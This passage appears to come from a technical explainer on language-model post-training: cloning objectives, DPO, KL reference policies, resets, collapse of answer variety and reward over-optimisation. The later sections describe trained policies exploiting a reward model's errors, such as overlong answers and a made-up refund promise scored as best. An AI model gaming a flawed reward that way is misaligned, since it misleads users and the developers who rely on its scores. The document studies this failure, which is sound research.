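How a clone learns from each demonstration also affects how much variety it keeps. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) weights each token in the cloning objective by how plausible it was under the model before cloning, on the premise that forcing a model to copy tokens to which it assigns very low probability can damage what it has already learned. One version, PriFT-prob, uses the original model's probability for the token as its weight.

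Another version, PriFT-mass, keeps or drops each demonstrated token according to its rank. It adds the token's probability under the original model to the probabilities of all other tokens that were no more likely, and keeps the token if the total is at least 0.5. If the three possible tokens had probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the totals would be 1.00, 0.60 and 0.25, so training would ignore a demonstration of the least likely one. The most likely token is always kept, even if its probability was low.

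An earlier method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), weights each token using its current probability under the model being trained. As a token becomes more likely, it gets more weight, which makes it even more likely. The table compares the methods' average scores on five mathematics tests, using Qwen3 8B, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Cloning method | Accuracy, before → after | Pass@16, before → after |
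|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 23.2 → 42.7 | 55.0 → 70.2 |
| DFT | 36.4 → 39.6 | 57.4 → 59.4 |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7 → 46.2 | 63.8 → 70.2 |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2 → 47.7 | 65.6 → 67.6 |

The DFT clone was 13 points more accurate than the ordinary clone before reinforcement learning but 3 points less accurate afterwards. It also started with almost the same accuracy as the PriFT-prob clone but finished nearly 7 points behind it. Pass@16 before reinforcement learning did predict that gap, at 57.4% for DFT and 63.8% for PriFT-prob. It did not predict that the ordinary clone would overtake DFT, since the ordinary clone had the lowest pass@16 of all.

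With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, PriFT-prob and DFT were equally accurate before reinforcement learning, but PriFT-prob was again more accurate afterwards. DFT still did better than ordinary cloning. PriFT-mass had the highest accuracy on both models before and after reinforcement learning, so the most accurate clone is sometimes also the best starting point.

Zhang and colleagues propose a related method, PEAR, which weights each token's loss based on what follows the token. The model gains little from learning a token if it would be unlikely to write the rest of the demonstration, so PEAR multiplies the token's loss by the probability of the rest under the model, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the demonstration. Limits keep the weights stable. For Qwen3 8B, average accuracy on mathematics after reinforcement learning was 41% with PEAR and 35% with ordinary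 cloning. A version that based the weight only on the current token did worse than ordinary cloning.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kang and colleagues, whose short examples were also close to the model's own writing but prepared it poorly. This may be because PriFT and PEAR keep the long solutions and change only the emphasis within them, while choosing short examples removes long reasoning altogether.

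### Tests that used preferences

All of these experiments rewarded verifiable success, and Kang and colleagues note that they didn't test DPO. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran DPO from different clones in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*. They compared ordinary cloning with two alternative objectives, based on the Pearson and squared Hellinger divergences, which keep the clone from moving too far from the pretrained model. They then ran DPO on every clone with the same set of comparisons. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

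| Model | Cloning objective | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Pearson | 5.1% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Squared Hellinger | 4.8% | 19.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Pearson | 6.2% | 23.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Squared Hellinger | 6.5% | 23.6% |

On both models, the clone with the best score gave the worst result after DPO. The differences are small, and a few other benchmark scores went the other way, so this is weaker evidence than the reversals with verifiable rewards.

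Lowering the learning rate during cloning, which makes each training update smaller, had a larger effect. Wang, Cheng and colleagues cut the rate to a quarter of its usual value for Llama and a twentieth for Mistral. The win rate after DPO rose from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral. These clones also scored slightly better before DPO, so the usual rule of choosing the best-scoring clone would have worked here. The experiments don't show whether the lower rate helped by giving DPO a better starting point or a better reference.

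More cloning can also help. *From SFT to RL* (2026) trained language models to find security flaws in software. DPO scored a relative 34.9% higher when it started from a clone trained for five passes over the demonstrations instead of one. The gain was 14.5% for ORPO, which combines cloning and preference training in one objective. One plausible reason is that a pretrained model can already hold a conversation, so it needs little cloning for chat, whereas finding flaws is a specialised skill that a single pass may not teach. Both studies used fixed comparisons, so the policy couldn't learn a missing skill by practising it during preference training.

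A developer who plans to train on preferences can't measure pass@64 on open-ended questions, because they have no answer key. A reward model could pick the best of 64 responses, but it might pick one that it scores too highly. The tournament between saved versions avoids this problem because it needs only held-out demonstrations, though the only evidence for it so far comes from the graph task. DPO also takes little enough compute that a developer can run it from several clones and ask judges to compare the final policies.

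## Should the reference be loosened, replaced, reset or dropped?

A developer who uses a clone as the reference must also decide how close to keep the new policy to it, and for how long. A fixed reference preserves the clone's faults along with its skills, so developers have tried weakening the penalty for departing from the reference, replacing it with a better model, updating it during training, and dropping it.

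### Loosening the penalty

The simplest change is to lower β. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu et al.) reports DPO runs on two cloned models, Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B, with each clone as its own reference. The table shows length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2.

| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clone, before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
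| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output |

Earlier projects had trained both Mistral and Tulu at β = 0.1, and the best values were five to ten times lower. But the safe range is narrow. Halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 lowered Mistral's score below its level at 0.1 and made Tulu fail completely.

The trouble arises partly because DPO compares the probabilities of whole responses, so a few tokens can account for most of the change. As β fell, a larger share of tokens moved far from their probabilities under the clone. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, and at β = 0.01 Mistral's answers were 75% longer than the clone's. Lower values of β also corrected more of the clone's ranking errors, even at 0.005, where the answers got worse.

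### Borrowing a stronger reference

DPO can use a reference other than the model it starts from. Liu and colleagues also tried two stronger models as references: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (which scores 20.55 on the same test) and Llama 3 70B Instruct (34.40). The table gives the best result for each pairing across several values of β.

| Reference | Score of Mistral-7B after DPO | Score of Tulu-2-7B after DPO |
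|---|---|---|
| The model's own clone | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral Instruct | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.37 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference helped only when it resembled the model in training. Both Mistral models share a base model, while Tulu-2-7B comes from Llama 2. With the Mistral reference, Tulu performed worse after DPO than before, and its output degenerated at β = 0.1 or below. However, similarity is hard to measure, and two models and two references are too few to establish a general rule.

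The DPO loss may explain why a mismatched reference causes trouble. Normally the policy starts out identical to the reference, so every pair starts with the same loss, 0.69. With a different reference, the starting losses vary. Suppose the policy's initial odds of giving the preferred response instead of the rejected one are 20 times the reference's. At β = 1, DPO then predicts the judge's choice with 95% confidence, and the loss is only 0.05. The pair has almost no effect on training, although the policy has learned nothing from it. Other pairs start with a confident wrong prediction and get too much weight.

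In the best pairing, Mistral-7B reached 20.25 with help from a reference that already scored 20.55, so the developer could have used the reference itself. Borrowing a reference makes more sense when it is better in some respect other than its average score. For robot control, Rudner and colleagues used a Gaussian-process clone, which was a better reference because it was more uncertain away from the demonstrations.

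### How a fixed reference can lose the best answer

Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that a fixed reference can fail even when the clone is good and the reward is perfect. They study REINFORCE, which reinforces responses in proportion to their reward and is the basis of PPO and GRPO. They compute its gradients exactly, averaging over every possible response instead of a sample, so unlucky sampling can't explain the failure.

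In the case they construct, the clone needs at most six samples on average to produce a best response. Expected reward then rises at every training step, but best responses become rarer. Before the policy comes within ε of the highest possible reward, the number of samples needed to see a best response grows to about e^(1/√ε), ignoring an unknown constant in the exponent. That is 22,000 for an ε of 0.01 and 485 million for an ε of 0.0025. The number of training steps grows at least as fast. Huang, Jiang and colleagues call this coverage collapse and prove that it can happen with or without a KL penalty to the clone.

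Reward can rise while the best answer disappears. As a simplified example, suppose a clone gives the best answer (reward 1) 20% of the time, a decent answer (reward 0.98) 60% of the time, and one of a thousand useless answers (reward 0) the other 20% of the time. Its average reward is 0.788.

REINFORCE changes the network's raw score for each answer in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. This product is 0.2 × 0.212 = 0.042 for the best answer and 0.6 × 0.192 = 0.115 for the decent one. Both scores rise, but the decent answer's rises nearly three times as fast because the policy gives that answer more often. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the best answer loses probability to the decent one.

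As training continues, the useless answers become rare and the average reward approaches 0.98. Without a penalty, the best answer's probability falls below one in a billion before it recovers. It falls this far because the best and decent answers have such similar rewards. If the decent answer had a reward of 0.9, the best answer's probability would fall only to about 11%.

A KL penalty counteracts this because it in effect gives neglected answers a bonus, but a penalty weak enough to let the optimal policy strongly favour the best answer does little until that answer has become very rare. If an answer is k times rarer than it was under the clone, the bonus is β log k. At β = 1 the bonus is substantial, but the optimal policy gives the best answer only 23% of the time. Raising that to 95% requires a β of about 0.005. The bonus then reaches 0.02, the gap between the two good answers, only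 once the best answer is 55 times rarer than under the clone. By that point its probability is 0.4%, and because its score changes in proportion to its probability, even doubling its advantage has little effect.

### Resetting the reference

The remedy is to keep the penalty strong but move the reference. Huang, Jiang and colleagues call their scheme approximate policy mirror descent (APMD). It repeats two steps:

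1. Make the current policy the reference.
2. Train until the policy is close to the best policy for that reference and β.

If every round reached its target exactly, the policy after t rounds would be

π_t(y) = π_ref(y) exp(t r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref is the original clone and Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the usual formula for the best policy with β divided by t. The table applies it to the example, with β = 1 in every round.

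| Rounds | Equivalent fixed β | Chance of best answer | Expected reward | KL to the original clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% | 0.788 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 0.901 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 29% | 0.986 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 48% | 0.990 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 95% | 0.999 | 1.35 |

Two hundred exact rounds at β = 1 lead to the same policy as one fixed penalty at β = 0.005, but in easier steps. Each round's target is close to its starting policy, so the best answer never becomes too rare to influence training, and its probability rises in every exact round.

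Real rounds only approximate their targets, and the errors can build up. Let C be the clone's response coverage and T the number of rounds. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that if each round ends within

1 / (64 C T² log(eT))

nats of its target, the final policy's expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most β log(2C)/T. For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives a best response at least half as often as the clone did. With C = 5, T = 200 and β = 1, the shortfall is at most 0.012, and "most" means at least 80% of prompts. The tolerance for each round, however, is about a hundred-millionth of a nat. Developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps before collecting new samples, which is unlikely to get anywhere near it.

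Huang, Jiang and colleagues assume fixed features to show that an algorithm can meet this tolerance in a reasonable time. The network represents each prompt and response as a list of numbers that never changes, training adjusts only the weights on those numbers, and the true reward is also a weighted sum of them. Under this assumption, the number of steps that a simplified PPO with resets needs grows in proportion to C/ε³ instead of exponentially. Real training changes the features too, and the theory treats each response as a single action instead of a sequence of tokens.

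Resetting has an advantage over a fixed reference only when ε is small. At ε = 0.01, 1/ε³ is a million, well above the 22,000 from the exponential formula. At 0.001, the exponential is far larger. Both formulas leave out constants, so a developer can't use them to work out when resets start to help. In a simulation of a similar constructed case, resetting every 100 steps reached the maximum much sooner than REINFORCE.

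For training on pairs of responses, resetting the reference requires only a small change to the loss. Online DPO samples both responses from the current policy but still divides by the original clone's probabilities, so it has the same optimum as training with a fixed penalty and is prone to the same collapse. Huang, Jiang and colleagues analyse a related method that divides by the latest policy's probabilities instead, and prove that it preserves coverage. However, their method needs the numerical difference between the two responses' rewards, whereas a judge only picks the winner. The training methods for the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models also reset the reference this way, in a loss with no separate KL term.

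### Resets in practice

Developers were updating the reference before this theory existed. Liu and colleagues cite *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2024), which found that updating the reference during training improved DPO.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of resetting the reference. The team used verifiable rewards and about 16,000 GPU hours to train a 1.5-billion-parameter clone, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. When they extended the first run without a reset, its score on coding problems dropped sharply. They then made the latest policy the reference, cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients, and resumed with the same settings. Scores on the validation problems began to rise again.

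Over eight runs with several resets, average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in coding. Later runs also changed the data, the reward and the number of samples, so the gains can't be attributed to the resets alone. Even in the second run, clearing the optimiser's state may explain part of the recovery.

The penalty in these runs was also much weaker than the one in the theory, since β was only 0.0001. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says that in ordinary runs the accumulated KL eventually dominates the objective and training stalls. So small a weight may matter because the KL estimate in the loss includes the reference's probability for a token divided by the policy's. A sampled token that the reference makes 20,000 times likelier than the policy does adds about 2 to the penalty, even at this β.

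*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2026) combines an updated reference with a corrected KL objective and a cap on sample weights. This method beat DAPO, a popular version of GRPO, by up to 6 percentage points on competition mathematics, but the comparison changes several things at once.

A moving average is a gentler alternative to resetting the reference to the latest policy. After every update, the reference closes a small part of the gap between it and the policy. If it closes 1% each time, it trails the policy by roughly 100 updates. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) mentions one "momentum-anchored" method, M-GRPO, among recent studies of sudden collapse in long runs. There is much less evidence for moving averages than for resets.

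Moving the reference, by any method, removes the bound on total drift from the clone. With a fixed penalty for moving away from the clone, the best policy can be at most R/β nats from it, where R is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, because any further and the penalty would exceed the largest possible gain in reward. With resets, this limit applies to each round separately. For R = 1 and β = 1, the fixed limit is 1 nat, but after 200 exact rounds the limit is 200 nats, which is enough for a policy to always give a response that the clone would practically never give.

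β therefore no longer indicates how close the policy is to the clone, because the number of rounds matters just as much. A developer who wants such a limit has to keep the original clone, measure the KL to it separately and decide when to stop.

### Dropping the reference

Removing the reference from the DPO loss leaves β log π(y) as the implicit reward. Liu and colleagues show that this corresponds to maximising reward plus an entropy bonus, which favours spreading probability widely. It is as if the reference gave every possible text the same probability, so nothing in the objective favours fluent language over gibberish. On Mistral-7B, the best version of this method scored 12.84, with answers more than twice as long as DPO's, while DPO with a well-chosen β scored 16.25.

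Methods designed to work without a reference add another restraint. ORPO keeps training the policy to imitate the preferred responses while it learns from the comparisons, so those responses act as the anchor. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token instead of the total, so a response doesn't score lower just for being longer.

ORPO's reported advantage over DPO depended on the β used for DPO. ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2, while Zephyr, a published DPO model trained at β = 0.1, scored 13.42. When Liu and colleagues lowered β to 0.01, DPO outperformed ORPO. A comparison with a badly tuned reference penalty is therefore weak evidence for removing the penalty.

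In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, many recent recipes, including DAPO, have no KL term. OLMo 2 had one, but Huang, Jiang and colleagues list Olmo 3 among the models trained without it. According to the survey, such methods rely on clipping, on how they select training problems and on how they scale rewards.

Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion before fresh samples arrive. DAPO uses a looser limit for increases than for decreases, so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can rise further. It also skips problems on which every sample succeeds or every sample fails, since these give no training signal.

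Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each batch, but not the total change over many batches, because it doesn't pull the policy back to where it began. In *Scaling Up RL*, the limits on a token's probability were a 20% fall and a 40% rise per batch. A token that starts at 1% could still reach 79% after 13 batches of 40% rises.

Whether a run needs a KL term may depend on its starting point. *Scaling Up RL* argues that the case for dropping it applies mostly to raw pretrained models. In its experiments, which started from a capable clone, even a small penalty kept the policy's choices more varied and training more stable, although a looser clipping limit also helped. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly finds, from theory and planning experiments, that the penalty stops useful but neglected options from becoming arbitrarily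 rare, though it lowers training accuracy somewhat and can limit learning when the starting model is weak.

### Why the penalty barely protects variety

The KL penalty, KL(new || clone), averages over what the new policy does. Suppose a clone solves a problem by algebra half the time and by geometry half the time. If training removes geometry completely, the KL is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty is less than 0.001 units of reward. The reverse, KL(clone || new), grows without bound as the new policy's probability of using either method approaches zero.

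| Chance of using geometry | KL(new \|\| clone) | KL(clone \|\| new) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.69 | 2.8 |
| 1 in a million | 0.69 | 6.2 |
| Never | 0.69 | Infinite |

Once geometry is rare, making it rarer costs practically nothing under the usual penalty.

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed this asymmetry in a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on unseen competition problems peaked, then made that version the reference and continued training with different KL weights. Without a penalty, accuracy on the unseen problems fell while the training reward kept rising. Weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall, and a weight of 1 prevented it by stopping almost all progress. Larger weights sharply reduced KL(new || reference) but reduced the reverse divergence much less.

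This experiment also shows that a single reset may not be enough, because the reference was already the best policy so far. The experiment didn't test the repeated resets that the theory calls for. Using the original base model as the reference made accuracy fall quickly.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that the usual direction of the KL penalty is a neglected cause of falling success over many attempts. Reversing the direction may not fix this. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that combining a reward with the reversed penalty changes the optimum, but the new optimum may also concentrate on few answers.

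They trace much of the lost variety to the optimum itself. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. When rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the clone's proportions, so a method the clone seldom uses stays rare at any β.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy approaches the clone with its wrong answers filtered out as β shrinks. That policy keeps the variety of the clone's correct answers, but a network may be unable to represent it exactly. Among the policies the network can represent, a small β makes correctness count for more than variety. In one of Dymetman's examples, which has three correct answers and two wrong ones, one candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers much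 as the clone does. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single answer on 88% of tries. When β is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective.

Training can lose variety even among equally good answers, for the same reason that it lost the best answer in the earlier example. An answer's score changes in proportion to its current probability, so the more common of two equally good answers gains probability relative to the other. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising expected reward therefore causes collapse by itself, and that a KL penalty only opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning. The drift slows as worse answers disappear, because the remaining advantages shrink.

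Huang, Xu and Li prove that for any fixed KL weight β, a large enough reward gap makes the policy concentrate on one strategy. If the reference uses two strategies equally, a reward advantage of only 4.6β gives the better one 99% of the probability. In their experiments with Qwen3-4B, GRPO scored 43.3% on the AIME 2026 competition both with and without a KL penalty, and long runs eventually collapsed in both cases.

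Losing variety within a task is different from forgetting other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, argues that reinforcement learning can shift behaviour on a new task while leaving older skills largely intact. Supervised training on the new task can instead reduce the probability of behaviour that uses those skills.

Several proposed remedies keep a reference policy but don't simply anchor the new policy to it. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the reference seldom gives. If the reference uses algebra nine times as often as geometry and β is 0.1, a correct geometric solution needs a bonus of 0.1 × log 9, or 0.22, for the optimal policy to use both methods equally often. ARMOR adds a correct solution from the reference to each batch of the policy's own attempts, so that training keeps reinforcing solutions the policy might otherwise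 lose.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the batch. If 12 of 16 correct solutions use algebra and four use geometry, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for each algebra solution and 4 for each geometry solution. This needs no reference policy, but the software must recognise when two solutions count as the same.

Huang, Xu and Li prompt the model to try four different strategies for each problem. They measure how much more likely each strategy's correct solutions are under the policy than under a fixed reference, and penalise differences in these gains between strategies. If all four gain equally, there is no penalty, however far the policy has moved from the reference. Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on AIME 2026 with this method. Adding the strategy prompts to GRPO without the balancing penalty left the model's score at 43.3%.

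## Does staying close to the clone guard against a flawed reward?

The KL penalty does little to preserve variety, but developers adopted it mainly to keep the policy's answers within the range that the reward model can score reliably. It offers limited protection against a flawed reward, because a policy can have a low KL divergence from its clone and still exploit the reward's errors.

### Where a reward model has to guess

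Suppose the shop's reward model learns from 50,000 comparisons of the clone's answers, or 100,000 answers in all. A kind of answer that the clone gives once in 1,000 tries will appear about 100 times. One that it gives once in a million tries has a 90% chance of never appearing. The reward model will still score such an answer, by extrapolating from answers that resemble it.

These guesses can cause trouble even if they are right on average. Suppose there are 1,000 equally poor answers that no judge has seen, and the errors in their scores average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The most overrated answer will typically score about 3.2 too high, and training will favour it. Underrated answers don't cancel this out, because the policy avoids them.

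Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how much less accurate a reward model is on responses that a cloned policy wouldn't generate. They used a "gold" reward model built from Llama 3 8B in place of human judges, and trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then paired responses generated during reinforcement learning with responses from the initial policy. The small model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs when a policy cloned from the reward model's training data could have generated every token of the new response. Agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, when the new response contained tokens that such a policy wouldn't generate. These responses became more common as training continued.

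"Supported" here means supported by the reward model's training data. That data matches what the shop's clone would write only if the clone wrote the answers that judges compared.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Overoptimisation means that true quality falls while the learned reward keeps rising. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of every run would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these. They then optimised the proxy reward with PPO or best-of-N, starting from a policy cloned from the InstructGPT demonstrations.

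The true reward first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL to the clone, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in true reward with two formulas:

best-of-N: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, best-of-N would reach its largest gain at a KL of 4 nats and lose all of it by 16 nats. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after trying up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats). It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (10 nats).

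Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mostly to the reward model's failures outside its training data. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, because if the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise of equal variance, half of every apparent gain would be real and the true reward would keep rising.

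Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher true rewards. A clone with 6 billion parameters started from a higher true reward than one with 1.2 billion but gained less, and its true reward peaked at almost the same KL.

The KL penalty acted like early stopping. At every penalty weight, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the clone. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance but not the true reward, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, though they warn that its effect may be sensitive to the training settings.

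Stopping early is useful if the developer knows when to stop. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a developer who sees only that reward has to ask people to judge samples along the way. The developer can also retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, to correct it where it has become unreliable. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with retraining between them, adds b d log k to the final true reward. Resetting the reference alone, as in the previous section, doesn't correct the reward model.

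### How far the comparisons let a policy go

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons. Their model treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of all responses relevant. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K nats, no method can gain more than

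σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

over the clone. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit, though it can still lead the policy into the reward model's errors. If p is 0.01, 100,000 comparisons support about 7.6 nats and 10 million support about 12.2. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the largest possible gain by only 27%.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

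The proposed KL budget has less support. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted up to 8,192 existing responses per prompt rather than training a policy. Nobody knows p for a real assistant either, so a developer can't use the formula to calculate how many nats a particular dataset allows.

Policies trained with a KL penalty still show the problem that Gao and colleagues found. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B against a judge built from Qwen3-14B, with a stronger model as the gold standard. At KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, the policy exploited the training judge much as it did without a penalty. A large enough weight would have prevented this by keeping the policy from changing at all, but no tested weight gave a measurable improvement under the gold standard.

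### Why KL can miss a large change

Suppose the clone gives some response with probability 10⁻²⁰, so that response will practically never appear in comparisons. A new policy gives it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the clone. The new policy's KL divergence from the clone is 0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻²⁰) + 0.99 × log 0.99, or about 0.4 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.04 units of reward, although the response has become 10¹⁸ times as likely.

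The χ² divergence reflects that ratio itself instead of its logarithm. Apart from constants that don't affect training, it is

C = Σ π(y) × π(y) / π_ref(y),

the average ratio under the new policy. For the response above, C is about 10¹⁶. C is 1 if the policy is identical to the clone, and 2 for the policy in the first shoe example that raised the direct answer from 20% to 60%.

The ratio limits how far a reward model's accuracy carries over from the clone to the new policy. By a standard inequality, the average error on the new policy's responses is at most √C times the root-mean-square error on the clone's. If the root-mean-square error is 0.05 and C is 2, the average error is at most about 0.07. If C is 10¹⁶, the limit is 5 million, which is too large to be useful.

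Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turn this into a training method called χ²-preference optimisation (χPO). It changes one line of DPO. The implicit reward becomes

β ( π(y)/π_ref(y) + log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) )

instead of β times the logarithm alone, and the software caps extreme differences between the two responses in a pair. The objective behind this formula penalises both χ² and KL. Keeping the KL term ensures that every response the clone can give keeps some probability, which the derivation requires.

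The new term sharply limits how much a high reward can raise a response's probability. Suppose the clone gives a response once in 1,000 times and the reward model scores it 1 point above everything else. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives that response 96% of the time under the KL penalty, but only about 0.9% of the time under χPO's objective. χPO therefore avoids most of the damage from a mistaken score, but it also loses most of the gain when the response really is that good.

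### What χPO guarantees

Huang, Zhan and colleagues give an example in which the comparisons can't reveal a mistake. Applied to the shop, suppose the clone gives the direct answer half the time, and that answer has a true reward of 0.5. Once in 2,000 times it mentions the warranty, which has a reward of 1, and just as often it promises a refund that the shop doesn't offer, which has a reward of 0. All its other answers also have a reward of 0.

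With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears. Suppose the reward model then guesses wrongly and swaps their scores. The best policies for this mistaken reward at β = 0.05 are:

| Policy | Direct answer | False promise | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| DPO | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| χPO | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

DPO does far worse than the clone. χPO roughly doubles the clone's reward, because it learns from the common answers and moves little probability to the rare ones. Raising β to 0.1 would prevent most of DPO's decline in this example, and DPO would give the direct answer 87% of the time. In a more complicated example, however, no value of β lets DPO do comparably well.

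The general guarantee is called single-policy concentrability. Choose any policy as a target, and let C be its average ratio to the clone. With n comparisons and a suitable β, χPO falls short of the target's true reward by at most about

√( C log |Π| / n ),

where |Π| is again the number of candidate policies. A target with a C of 100 needs 25 times as many comparisons as one with a C of 4. DPO's guarantee instead depends on the largest C of any candidate policy, even if the target stays close to the clone. The clone has a C of 1, so with enough data χPO shouldn't end up much worse than the clone.

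The proof assumes that the clone generated the compared responses, that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the best policy. The developer must also choose β without knowing the target's C. The full bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards and is at least 22,000 for rewards from 0 to 5, so a developer can't use the bound to decide how many comparisons to collect. Song and colleagues analysed online training using local coverage, which limits the candidate policies by their KL to the clone. Policies within that limit can still have an enormous C.

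Huang, Zhan and colleagues tested χPO on summarising Reddit posts, starting from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia clone. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and each figure is an average over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
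| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At its best setting, χPO was only 0.7 points ahead of DPO, which is within the margin of error. A poor choice of β or too much training harms χPO less than DPO, though too much training still hurt it at β = 0.05. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at equal β, where χPO holds the policy much closer to the clone.

### Forbidding unsupported actions

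A stricter approach is to rule out some actions. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for robot control called PRC. It clones the recorded behaviour, learns a reward from comparisons, and then allows only actions that the clone would take with probability at least p. In a given situation, no action can then become more than 1/p times as likely as it was under the clone, and the policy is not penalised for differing from the clone within this limit.

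Robot movements don't have separate probabilities to check, so the working version lets reinforcement learning choose any movement within a fixed-size box around the clone's prediction. The box doesn't depend on the clone's estimate of its own uncertainty, so it avoids the overconfidence that made some earlier KL penalties fail.

The first version of the paper, *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024), reports results on nine datasets of simulated running and hopping, each with a million labelled pairs of clips. PRC averaged 74.4, compared with 48.8 for the clone, 57.9 for reinforcement learning without a penalty and 58.9 with a KL penalty. A method that learned from the true rewards averaged 81.2. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty scored higher than PRC on two of the three hopping datasets.

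These scores are for the best policy at any point in training, so they don't show any later decline. But the researchers describe several runs, with and without a KL penalty, in which the true reward fell as the learned reward rose. In the PRC runs they show, the two rewards moved together.

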